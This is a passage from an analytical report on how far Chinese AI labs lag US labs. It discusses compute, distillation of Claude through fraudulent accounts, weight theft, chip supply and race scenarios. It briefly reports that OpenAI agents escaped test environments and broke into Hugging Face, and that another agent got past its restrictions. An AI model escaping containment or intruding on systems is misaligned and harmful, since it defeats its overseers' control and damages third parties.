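But a ratio of 3.5 can't be right for every Chinese laboratory. Z.ai spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. At tenfold growth a year, that implies a lag of at least 12 months, but CAISI measured Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as six months behind. So small laboratories seem to lag much less than their compute spending implies.

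Fast catch-up progress doesn't solve the puzzle either. It gives the right number of months, but it is a measurement of how quickly followers have caught up and doesn't explain how they did it.

Chinese researchers might get more out of each chip. They have strong reasons to, and DeepSeek has developed well-known methods for saving compute. Epoch AI doubts that this is the main explanation, because laboratories with more chips can test more ideas and American laboratories can adopt what Chinese ones publish. Copying ideas also has limits, since even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for the training run, while the leader continued to advance.

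The present lag may also reflect an earlier ratio of US to Chinese compute. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the ratio hasn't changed much so far, which would explain why the lag hasn't either. It expects US data-centre construction and limits on Chinese chip supply to keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years, and possibly to widen it. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between the two countries' AI may already be widening.

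### Whether there is one scale

All these lags are based on the assumption that one number can rank the two countries' models. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, questions this in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*. He suggests thinking of capability as a set of user–task pairs. American models lead on tasks that a skilled user can do with them but not with Chinese ones. But some tasks require a strong model that users can run on their own machines without the developer's permission, and Chinese models lead on those. How much each lead matters depends on the user.

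The objection is right about single figures such as seven months. Item response theory assigns each model one ability, which poorly describes a model that is first at building websites but more than seven months behind in mathematics. Someone choosing a model to run inside a hospital may have good reason to ignore the index.

This objection has less force for the automation of AI research, because the users are then a few large laboratories. The Chinese lead that Webster describes comes from openness, but American laboratories can download Kimi K3 too, while Moonshot can't download Fable 5. The objection also doesn't apply to compute ratios, which don't depend on any ranking of models. It is still uncertain which skills matter most in research. China's lag could be close to zero if laboratories are held back mainly by writing efficient code for chips, and longer than the average if they are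 held back by solving very hard problems.

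## Records of copying, theft and chip purchases

China's smaller laboratories trail by fewer months than their shortage of chips would predict, and copying may explain part of the difference. Records of copying became much more complete in 2026, although most come from one American company. A follower can also pick up the leader's ideas, steal a finished model or get more chips. In an intelligence explosion, the value of each route would depend heavily on how long it takes. In the simulated run, the leader needs only six weeks to make what used to be a year of software progress.

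### Distillation on a large scale

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI offers customers tools for this, and a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the large model (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, each consisting of a request and Claude's answer. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them.

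The reported numbers then rose quickly. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) described a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It also gave totals for four other companies.

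| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million |

These add up to about 190 million, twelve times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the periods differ in length, so the table doesn't reliably show who copies most. It also leaves out transcripts that laboratories got from middlemen. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought some from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' prompts and the models' replies.

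The Chinese laboratories also used Claude to help with their research. Anthropic says that Alibaba used it to build training environments and study new model designs, that Z.ai used it to grade other models' answers and write training tasks, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. A laboratory that is behind can therefore use the leader's model to do some of its research, as well as copy the model's answers.

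Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. It says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is true, tests of the lag that were run through those companies' services might have measured Claude instead of their models. Tests run on downloaded copies of the models would not have this problem.

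Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic attributes the campaigns using account records that only it holds, though in February it said that other companies had confirmed some of its findings. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against them. The main Chinese reply came from an interested party too. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Tian called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fake accounts to get around a ban. Anthropic's September report later accused SenseTime as well.

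### How many months distillation recovers

A count of exchanges doesn't show how many months distillation recovers. IFP estimates that it recovers 6.5 of the 13 months implied by the compute gap. This estimate relies on evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, which ChinaTalk calls useful but scarce.

At the recent pace of progress, 6.5 months corresponds to a factor of about 3.5 in effective compute. Epoch AI similarly guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a laboratory needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both estimates draw on the same experiments, in which DeepSeek trained small models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

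In the experiments, some abilities transferred much better than others. R1 scored 97.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems, and a somewhat smaller student model scored 94.3. On difficult science questions, which demand more knowledge, R1 scored 71.5 percent and the student 62.1. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 percent in mathematics but only 33.8 in science. Epoch AI infers that distillation reduced the compute needed by several orders of magnitude for the mathematics but only a few-fold for the science. It also warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. If so, measuring a lag on familiar tests would make distillation look more valuable than it is.

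Other writers think the effect of distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is overrated. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason but far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing access to American models would not stop that progress or slow it much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more cautious. It accepts that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster, but finds the impact of the campaigns disclosed in February "very mixed". It also says that much of what people call distillation is routine cleaning of existing data, which more than one company's model can do.

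A follower that copies a leading model probably still has to do a lot of original work, because a model generally has to practise long tasks to become reliable at them. In this practice, called reinforcement learning, the model tries many approaches and learns from which ones succeed. Epoch AI points out that a follower still has to build the practice environments and run the training itself. Transcripts from a stronger model give the follower's model a better starting point, but they don't replace the practice.

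The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Chinese progress can come mainly from original work even if copying halves the measured lag. Suppose a laboratory's own efforts increase its effective compute tenfold a year, and distillation keeps that compute 3.5 times higher than it would otherwise be. Nearly all of the laboratory's progress over several years is then its own work. If it loses access to American models, it falls back once by 6.5 months and then continues at the same pace.

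The surge in copying is also inconclusive. If Anthropic's figures reflect a real twelvefold rise, the capability gap should have narrowed noticeably in 2026, but by Epoch AI's measure it hardly did. Laboratories may already have had all the data they could use, in which case more exchanges of the same kind would add little. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, were enough to distil R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

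### Blocking the copies

In October, Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, on early evidence, new safeguards had reduced the data harvested by such attacks by about 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times reports in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* that this figure refers to the text of Claude's reasoning, which is especially valuable for training, and that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI reports a similar improvement. According to ChinaTalk, testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 percent of the time and now succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

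Even a 99 percent cut in these exchanges might leave enough data to distil a model. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they contained about 1.2 trillion tokens. One percent of that is about 12 billion, three times what it took to distil R1. The comparison is loose because long programming tasks probably need far more data than mathematics problems, and Anthropic's percentages may not apply equally to every company.

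Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills from copying better than others. A user who has Claude write software must be able to see what it does on the user's own machine. ChinaTalk argues that this leaves much of an AI's programming skill open to copying, and programming is where China appears to have copied most and is closest to the United States. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

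A follower that fails to copy one model can also switch to another. Z.ai tried to copy cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Z.ai then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's top model. One company's defences therefore protect the American lead only if other American companies' models are equally hard to copy or clearly worse.

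The new safeguards offer a test of IFP's estimate. If they hold and other companies match them, the Chinese lag should grow from about seven months towards thirteen. If the lag doesn't grow even then, original work must matter more than IFP thinks. We won't know until at least one new generation of Chinese models is released, because the current ones have already learned from the earlier data.

### Models that never leave the building

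Keeping a model private protects it from distillation much better than hiding its reasoning does. Anthropic says it has not observed any attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

A laboratory can weaken this route by delaying the release of its models, because the follower can begin copying only once it has access and then has to train. Copying can begin very quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Training takes longer. If the leader holds each model back for two months and the follower needs three months to train its own, the copy reflects what the leader had at least five months earlier.

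At the recent pace, effective compute grows by a factor of only 2.6 in five months, so a distilled model that is five months behind is still close to the best. In the simulated run, the leader's AI in month 6 is about 13 doublings better than it was five months earlier. Even if the follower finishes training in one month, its copy is more than seven doublings behind. A follower that relies on distillation can't reduce its lag below some minimum, and during an explosion each month of that lag leaves it much further behind.

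Delaying releases longer therefore hurts the follower as well as the leader's customers. ChinaTalk reasons that if American labs delayed their releases by another six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between American and Chinese models might barely change. The leader could still use its unreleased models for research in the meantime.

If the leader releases nothing once it has automated its research, the follower can learn only from the last public model, which won't include anything the leader discovers afterwards. That model could still help the follower automate its own research sooner, which would reduce the starting lag.

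### Ideas, papers and people

The ideas behind a model can spread even when the model itself doesn't. Epoch AI's best example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although Epoch says little information about it was public. Several laboratories also had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

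Sometimes a follower only needs to know that a method works. Once one laboratory has shown this, others can put all their effort into that method instead of spreading their experiments over many possibilities. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after the first one did. A product announcement gives followers this benefit, even without a paper or a leak.

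Waiting can also make the same work cheaper. According to ChinaTalk, leading laboratories buy training environments and specialised data early at a high price, and vendors later sell them more widely for much less. For this reason, ChinaTalk suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months in total from following close behind. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* gives a similar account from conversations in the industry. An exclusive contract ends, a Chinese laboratory buys the material, and the gap narrows after a round of training. On this account, the lag reflects when companies get access and is weak evidence about the quality of their researchers.

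Researchers also carry ideas when they change jobs, but probably not mainly towards China. Some leave rich laboratories for poorer ones, while others move in the opposite direction. Epoch AI finds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Epoch therefore doubts that the exchange of ideas favours the follower enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

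No one has separately estimated the effect of these routes in months. In an intelligence explosion, they would face the same problem as distillation. In the simulated run, the leader gains almost 18 doublings in seven months, the time the AlphaFold team needed. The leader would also have less reason to announce anything.

AI could speed up imitation too. If it made reproducing a known result eight times as fast, as it does for research in the simulation, seven months would shrink to less than four weeks, or about seven weeks for a follower that works at half the leader's speed. But the follower doesn't have such AI until it automates its own research in month 6, when the gap is already at its widest. After that, a steady supply of hints could help it close the gap much faster than the simulation implies.

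### Stolen weights

Theft of a model's weights could remove a lead within days. Parrack wrote in October 2026, citing RAND's 2024 assessment of laboratory security, that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help to do so. Parrack therefore calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as another country could take much of it overnight.

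Since RAND's assessment, the companies have also had trouble containing their own AI. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack notes that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about improper activity by its agents. The incidents involved escaping AI rather than spies breaking in, but they exposed weak controls inside a leading laboratory and showed that AI can carry out serious intrusions. A state with similar systems would presumably be a more dangerous thief than it was in 2024, although defenders have such systems too.

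It is easier to work out how a theft would affect a lead than how likely a theft is. The table extends the two-laboratory run and is again this report's own illustration. The follower starts six months behind and, because it has fewer chips, improves its software 1.9 times more slowly than the leader at the same level. Each figure is the gap in doublings. In this illustration, a successful theft closes the gap on the day it happens.

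| Month | No theft | Theft in month 3 | Theft in month 6 | Theft in month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.1 | 3.1 | 0 | 16.1 |
| 9 | 15.8 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 12 | 13.4 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 18 | 8.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The gap reopens after every theft because the thief has the leader's AI but not its chips, so each further doubling takes the thief 1.9 times as long. After a theft in month 6, the lag grows back to almost three months by month 12 and to six months by month 19. The gap in doublings still stays near two, because by then the leader is approaching the software ceiling and each month of lag represents less progress.

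A later theft leaves a smaller gap for the same reason, but an early one does more to prevent a large gap from forming. If the follower managed a theft every three months from month 0, it would never be more than about four doublings behind.

The table overstates what the thief gains, because it assumes that the weights contain everything the leader has learned. A trained model doesn't come with the code and methods that produced it, and the follower needs those to train a better one. The follower could, however, use copies of the stolen model as researchers to help rebuild them. Under the run's equations, rebuilding takes a little over three months, and the gap in month 12 is then about four doublings instead of two. A one-month delay in getting the stolen model to work raises that gap only from 2.1 to 2.6 doublings.

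Parrack argues that the leader should be willing to give up some of its lead to protect the rest. In the run, if the leader waits three months to secure its laboratory before automating research, and this prevents any theft, it is 11 doublings ahead in month 12. If it hurries instead, it is 13 ahead without a theft and two ahead after a theft in month 6. Waiting therefore gives a larger average gap in month 12 if the chance of that theft is above about one in five. Nobody knows whether three months would be enough to keep out a determined state, and a leader that waits and still has its model stolen has also lost the time.

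Stealing a model would remove most of the difference in quality between the two countries' AI, but it would not provide any more compute to run it on. Parrack estimates that even if both countries had equally good AI, the United States could run about nine times as much of it, because it has about nine times the compute.

### More chips

A follower can't copy chips, so it has to buy them legally, rent them in other countries, smuggle them in or make its own. CNAS lists smuggling, remote access to foreign hardware and distillation as China's ways around its compute deficit. Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of compute because of limited capital as well as American export controls. Some of them would still be behind if every restriction were lifted.

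Adding chips speeds up research less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that an American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart does research only about 1.9 times as fast, as if speed rose with the square root of compute. If the Chinese laboratory doubled its compute and the American one added none, the compute ratio would fall to 1.75 and the speed ratio to 1.3. Suppose the leader reaches a given level of capability six months after automating its research, and the follower automates six months later than the leader. The follower would then reach that level about eight months after the leader, instead of eleven.

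In the run, when the chips arrive matters as much as how many arrive. If extra chips double the follower's compute in month 6, it is about nine doublings behind in month 12, compared with 13 without them. If the chips arrive in month 9, it is 11 behind. Chips that arrive in month 12 don't affect the first year, but they reduce the gap in month 18 from eight doublings to six.

Deliveries on this scale normally take longer than that. If a follower's compute grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips has, it would take seven months to double, and the leader would be buying chips too. If most of a software explosion happens within half a year, the chips that matter are mainly those already installed when it begins.

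Legal sales before the explosion are therefore more important than sales during it. The most capable chips come from American companies, so the US government can loosen or tighten this supply by changing its rules, but it can't take back chips it has already allowed to be sold. Epoch AI considers the future of export controls hard to predict and names it as one of the main things the compute gap depends on.

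Renting chips is faster than buying them because they are already running in a data centre. A follower that saw an explosion begin could in principle rent more within days, if their owners were willing. But the leader's government might be able to cut off this access, and ChinaTalk warns that Chinese laboratories could soon lose it. If that happened just as the explosion started, the follower would slow down when speed mattered most.

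Smuggling avoids that risk once the chips are inside the country. But smuggled chips don't appear in official sales figures, so any estimate of China's compute might be too low, and so might any estimate of a Chinese laboratory's speed based on it. Smuggled chips also arrive in secret shipments over a long period, so smuggling can build up a stock beforehand but is a poor way to respond to a sudden acceleration.

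A government could act faster by pooling the chips its country already has. Suppose the Chinese laboratory in Parrack's comparison holds a third of China's compute. If Beijing gave it the rest, its compute would triple. The American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and the two would work at nearly the same speed. The one-third share is invented, and moving work between different kinds of chips in scattered data centres would cause delays. The United States could respond by pooling its own, much larger stock, if its companies and government could agree.

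China's own chip production is the slowest route. The main obstacle is making enough chips, rather than designing them. Huawei's Ascend 910B was slower than Nvidia's H100 but, Blablová and Rahman found, cheaper by the same factor, so a buyer got the same computation for the money. According to the AI Futures Project, Huawei's best chips needed advanced wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. SMIC, the main Chinese alternative, got fewer working chips from each wafer, and those chips performed worse. To catch up, SMIC would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has built.

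The AI Futures Project forecast that Chinese chip production would not grow quickly enough to matter by 2027. That forecast is now fairly old, but Epoch AI has a similar outlook for the next two or three years and expects China's chances of catching up in chip production to improve only after that. An intelligence explosion that starts soon and lasts for months would end before new Chinese factories could affect it. If it starts in the 2030s, or takes years because limited compute slows it, those factories could matter more than anything the follower can copy.

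## Scenario studies of the US–China race

In a real race, copying, chip supplies, returns to research and government policy would all affect the lead at once. A scenario study assumes something about each and works out what would happen. This can show whether the assumptions are consistent, and sometimes which ones the outcome depends on, but not how likely the outcome is. Each added event makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. A scenario that needs five independent events, each with a 70 percent chance, has only a 17 percent chance of coming true.

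### A small lead that survives an explosion

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI to speed up its own research and leads its competitors by three to nine months. China's leading company, DeepCent, is short of chips, so China sends all its new chips, both domestic and smuggled, to a single site. The site comes to hold 10 percent of the world's AI compute, about as much as one top American laboratory. In 2027, OpenBrain automates coding and its research accelerates. China falls behind in software and steals the weights of OpenBrain's model.

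*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, explains the numbers behind the story. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent, and it expected little change through 2027. In the story, China puts two thirds of its chips into one national project, while American chips stay spread across companies, the largest of which has 15 to 20 percent of the world total. The fivefold US advantage therefore shrinks to 1.5- to 2-fold between the two leading projects. The group considers this scenario generous to China because it assumes weak export controls, fast pooling of chips in China and hardly any pooling in the United States.

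These compute shares roughly fit the lag in the story. At the recent pace of progress, a compute ratio of 1.5 to 2 corresponds to a lag of two to four months. In the story, China stays three to six months behind through 2028 and never quite catches up, even though it keeps stealing secrets and weights.

The group also estimates that a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best human, would make progress only 25 times as fast, because experiments would still need chips. At that speed, three months would bring more than six years of progress at the recent pace. A follower three months behind would have about a millionth of the leader's effective compute. If a model were stolen, the leader would have ten times that model's effective compute about two weeks later. So the story's narrow lead could be overwhelming at the height of the explosion.

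Many readers thought the story underrated China, partly because China has so many talented researchers. The AI Futures Project replies that even a two- to fourfold advantage in talent would matter little compared with a shortage of compute. That claim seems too strong for the period before AI research is automated. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, that much extra talent would make software progress 23 to 52 percent faster, which is about what the American project would gain from its 1.5- to 2-fold advantage in chips. The reply is more convincing once AI does most of the research, since human researchers are then a tiny part of the workforce.

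The United States is now better placed than the story assumed on three points. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months, slightly more than in the story. Parrack estimates the ratio of US to Chinese compute at nine, compared with five in the story. The story also has China start to pool its chips in 2026, but in December of that year 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still described an industry divided between giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of start-ups.

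The scenario's pace is harder to judge, because most of its acceleration comes in 2027. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled, far short of the 25-fold speedup that the scenario reaches later. The AI Futures Project has since become less confident of a very fast takeoff, and its newer model reflects this.

The forecast also depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that both countries want most. One reader of *Why America Wins* was surprised that it included no scenario in which China invades the island, and said "all bets would be off" after an invasion. The story assumes that the explosion happens soon and that the chip supply continues. The AI Futures Project agrees that if the explosion comes in the 2030s instead, China would be in a strong position, with more energy and perhaps its own advanced chips.

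The group thinks enforcement of export controls could determine how long the American lead lasts. It expects a slight lead in 2027 that falls to nearly nothing by 2030 if enforcement is weak, and a large lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond if it is strong. It estimates that moving from weak to strong enforcement would cost a few hundred million dollars. The agency responsible had a budget of about $200 million at the time.

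### Policies for a wider lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) presents two futures that differ mainly in American policy. In the wide-lead future, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the near-parity future, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China also puts its models to use faster than the US does in its economy and armed forces, which shifts the balance of power towards China even though its models are slightly worse.

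The wide-lead future requires Washington to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese use of foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking tools and make distillation harder. In the near-parity future, Washington leaves these gaps open or allows more chip sales. The gaps are large. Anthropic cites federal charges against three people for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Export controls cover chip sales but not remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to cover remote use too, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

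A lead of 12 to 24 months is possible on Anthropic's assumptions, but the compute advantage alone would not produce the upper end. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China if export controls were tightened. At the recent pace, that corresponds to a lead of about 12 months. A 24-month lead would require 100 times as much compute.

Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and better AI then speeds up the next round of research. The lag formula from growth theory gives a rough idea of how much this could add. Suppose the lag was seven months in May 2026 and the leader works 1.9 times as fast as the follower would at the same level. If nothing leaks, the lag would reach 25 months by January 2028. If leaks keep it at seven months until January 2027 and then stop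 completely, it would reach about 18 months by the same date.

So the wide lead depends on ending nearly all copying soon. Yet by Anthropic's count, Chinese companies collected far more of Claude's output in the summer of 2026 than they had before. China's measured lag has also shown no clear upward trend since 2023, despite the American advantage in chips. Anthropic attributes this to the gaps in policy, which is plausible but would be confirmed only if the lag grew after those gaps closed.

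Anthropic would profit from most of the policies it recommends. Export controls hold back its rivals, rules against distillation protect its product, and promoting American AI abroad brings it customers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, though it accepts that some of the companies believe what they say. Anthropic's figures could still be right, but its financial interest is a reason to look at the scenarios it leaves out.

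Anthropic describes neither a future in which tight controls push China to build a competitive chip industry sooner nor one in which the United States slows down on purpose. It finds little evidence that controls would have this effect on China, citing an analysis that expects Huawei to produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for such a slowdown, while still wanting democracies to stay ahead, as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*.

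### Slowing down with more chips

The usual objection to slowing down is that the United States has no time to spare. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the country is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". Trump has also opposed slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

In October 2026, Parrack argued that the United States can pace its AI research because its main advantage over China is a lead of several years in compute, rather than a few months in research. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running research on the best models below full speed while continuing to put AI to use. A laboratory could do this by limiting the compute it uses for research and using the rest to serve customers or improve safety and security.

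The argument starts from the estimate that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the American laboratory cut its research compute to twice that of the Chinese laboratory, it would free 43 percent of that compute and still do research about 1.4 times as fast at equal capability. Its lead would therefore keep growing if there were no copying.

"Several years" may overstate the US lead in chips. If China's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, it will reach today's American total in a little under two years. That is still much longer than seven months, and a lead in chips, unlike a lead in models, can't be stolen overnight.

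Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. The first is that China pools its compute and the United States can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that a country's total compute matters less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips. It finds that China has enough to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as they grow to 300,000 or 500,000. By 2030, though, a single leading model might need millions. On this view, pooling could keep China close for a few years, but keeping up would get harder if training runs kept growing.

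Pooling is especially dangerous for a leader that is also holding back. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies publish audited figures on how they use their compute and limit the share that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute devoted to this. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

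Suppose only the American laboratory adopts the cap, and its Chinese counterpart keeps using 64 percent. The American laboratory's research compute would fall from 3.5 times the Chinese laboratory's to about 0.8 times. China's seven-month lag would shrink by only about one month in a year, because research speed rises less than proportionally with compute. But if China also tripled its laboratory's compute by pooling chips, the lag would shrink by about six months, nearly eliminating the US lead.

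Export controls could also fail during a US slowdown. A slowdown gives China more time to build or buy chips, so it would hurt the US most if China's supply were growing quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes Beijing's plan as catching up in chips over about ten years while accepting somewhat weaker models. If that schedule is right, a one-year delay gives China about a tenth of the time it needs. The same delay could help China far more if Washington relaxed the controls.

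The last possibility is that the United States miscalculates and China pulls ahead. With equal methods, an American laboratory three months behind but working 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months, assuming it noticed that it was behind. But a Chinese laboratory that had secretly automated its research might already be advancing many times faster, and the 1.9-fold advantage would help little until the American laboratory automated its research too.

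### A follower that depends on the leader

Parrack treats copying as a threat to the lead, but copying also ties China's progress to America's. mtslive's *America First* questions the assumption that China would overtake a slower United States, because some Chinese progress depends on American models. In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese laboratories would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice as far as now, if they couldn't follow the Americans closely.

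American laboratories would develop new models more slowly if the government limited the compute they use for research or how far they may automate it. ChinaTalk expects that the US would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. At the recent pace, training with half as much compute sets a laboratory back about three and a half months, and training with a quarter as much sets it back about seven.

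That loss happens once, but a laboratory that also has less compute for experiments falls further behind where it would otherwise have been each month. The damage is limited because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. If it catches up, it can advance only as fast as its own chips and ideas allow, which might be quite slow with a sixteenth of the compute.

The other policy lets American laboratories develop models as before but makes them wait longer before release. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold, or even widen, since copying would slow down too. American companies would lose revenue, though it wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese rivals. But release delays do little to slow research itself, so a laboratory could go through most of an intelligence explosion before its next model was approved.

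ChinaTalk's estimate of how much China depends on America is uncertain because it relies heavily on IFP's figure for distillation. If distillation is worth two months rather than six and a half, slower progress at the American frontier would hold China back less. Chinese laboratories would then be achieving much more with their own chips than would be expected from the compute ratio, which would weaken Parrack's argument too.

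### Months that OpenAI lost without a policy

A leader can lose time without deciding to slow down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after another agent got past its restrictions, and it then cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Parrack estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months in total from failed training runs, the pauses and the cancelled release.

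A training pause delays the laboratory's own progress, whereas a cancelled release delays customers and any rival that hoped to copy the model. The laboratory still keeps what it learned from building the model. At the recent pace, two weeks without progress forfeits about 9 percent growth in effective compute. At ten times that pace, the same two weeks would forfeit a 2.4-fold increase.

OpenAI seems to have recovered fairly quickly. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's newest Fable model on Epoch's index and trailed it slightly on Artificial Analysis's. The setback hurt the American lead even less than it hurt OpenAI, because other American labs were close to OpenAI. A country with several leading labs is less exposed to one company's accidents than one that has put most of its chips into a single project.

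Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might not slow the United States overall if it prevented such setbacks. This is possible, but an American laboratory that cut its research compute to twice that of its Chinese counterpart would work about 25 percent more slowly, losing three months of progress a year. The slower pace would have to prevent about three months of pauses and failures each year to make up for that. OpenAI might have lost close to that much time in its bad summer, but one summer at one company isn't enough to tell how often such setbacks will happen or how many of them a slower pace would prevent.

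### Months or chips

The four studies start from similar facts but make different assumptions about chips and copying.

| Study | Chinese lag at the start | Compute ratio, US to China | Effect of copying | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 3 to 6 months | 5 between countries, 1.5 to 2 between leading projects | China steals secrets and weights but can't close the gap | Stays at 3 to 6 months through 2028 |
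| Anthropic | At least several months | About 11 between countries if controls tighten | Keeps China close unless policy stops it | Grows to 12 to 24 months, or stays at a few |
| Parrack | A few months | 9 between countries, 3.5 between laboratories | Could erase the lead overnight | The US can give some up and rebuild it |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months | 16 between top laboratories | Brings China about 6 or 7 months closer | Shrinks if the US limits research, holds if it delays releases |

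All four treat chips as important. The most important disagreement for policy is whether a lead of months is worth protecting for its own sake or is just a result of having more chips. Sacks's remark assumes that a lost month can't be regained, while Parrack thinks a country with enough chips can regain it.

The leakage formula supports Parrack when the leader has plenty of time to recover. If half of the gap leaks every six months, a leader that suffers a single setback recovers half of the lost ground in six months and three quarters in a year. Epoch's measurements are at least consistent with this, since the lag has varied without drifting steadily up or down.

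In an intelligence explosion, the leader may not have time to regain any lead it has lost. In the two-laboratory simulation, a pause that cut a six-month lead to three months just before automation would lower the peak gap from 16 doublings to about nine. Extra chips would make the gap last longer but wouldn't bring its peak back to 16 doublings.

The value of a month's lead therefore depends on when AI research is automated. If that is several years away, a two-month pause now hardly matters, while chips sold to China now could still be in use when it happens. If it is only months away, the pause could halve the leader's greatest advantage. Forecasts differ by years, so governments can't be sure which situation they face.

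How much total compute matters also depends on what the lead is for. A country that wants AI workers throughout its economy and armed forces needs to draw on its whole stock of chips, and RAND put the US share of total compute capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent. For a short burst of research in one laboratory, CSIS's point about concentrated compute matters more, and so does a lead of a few months.

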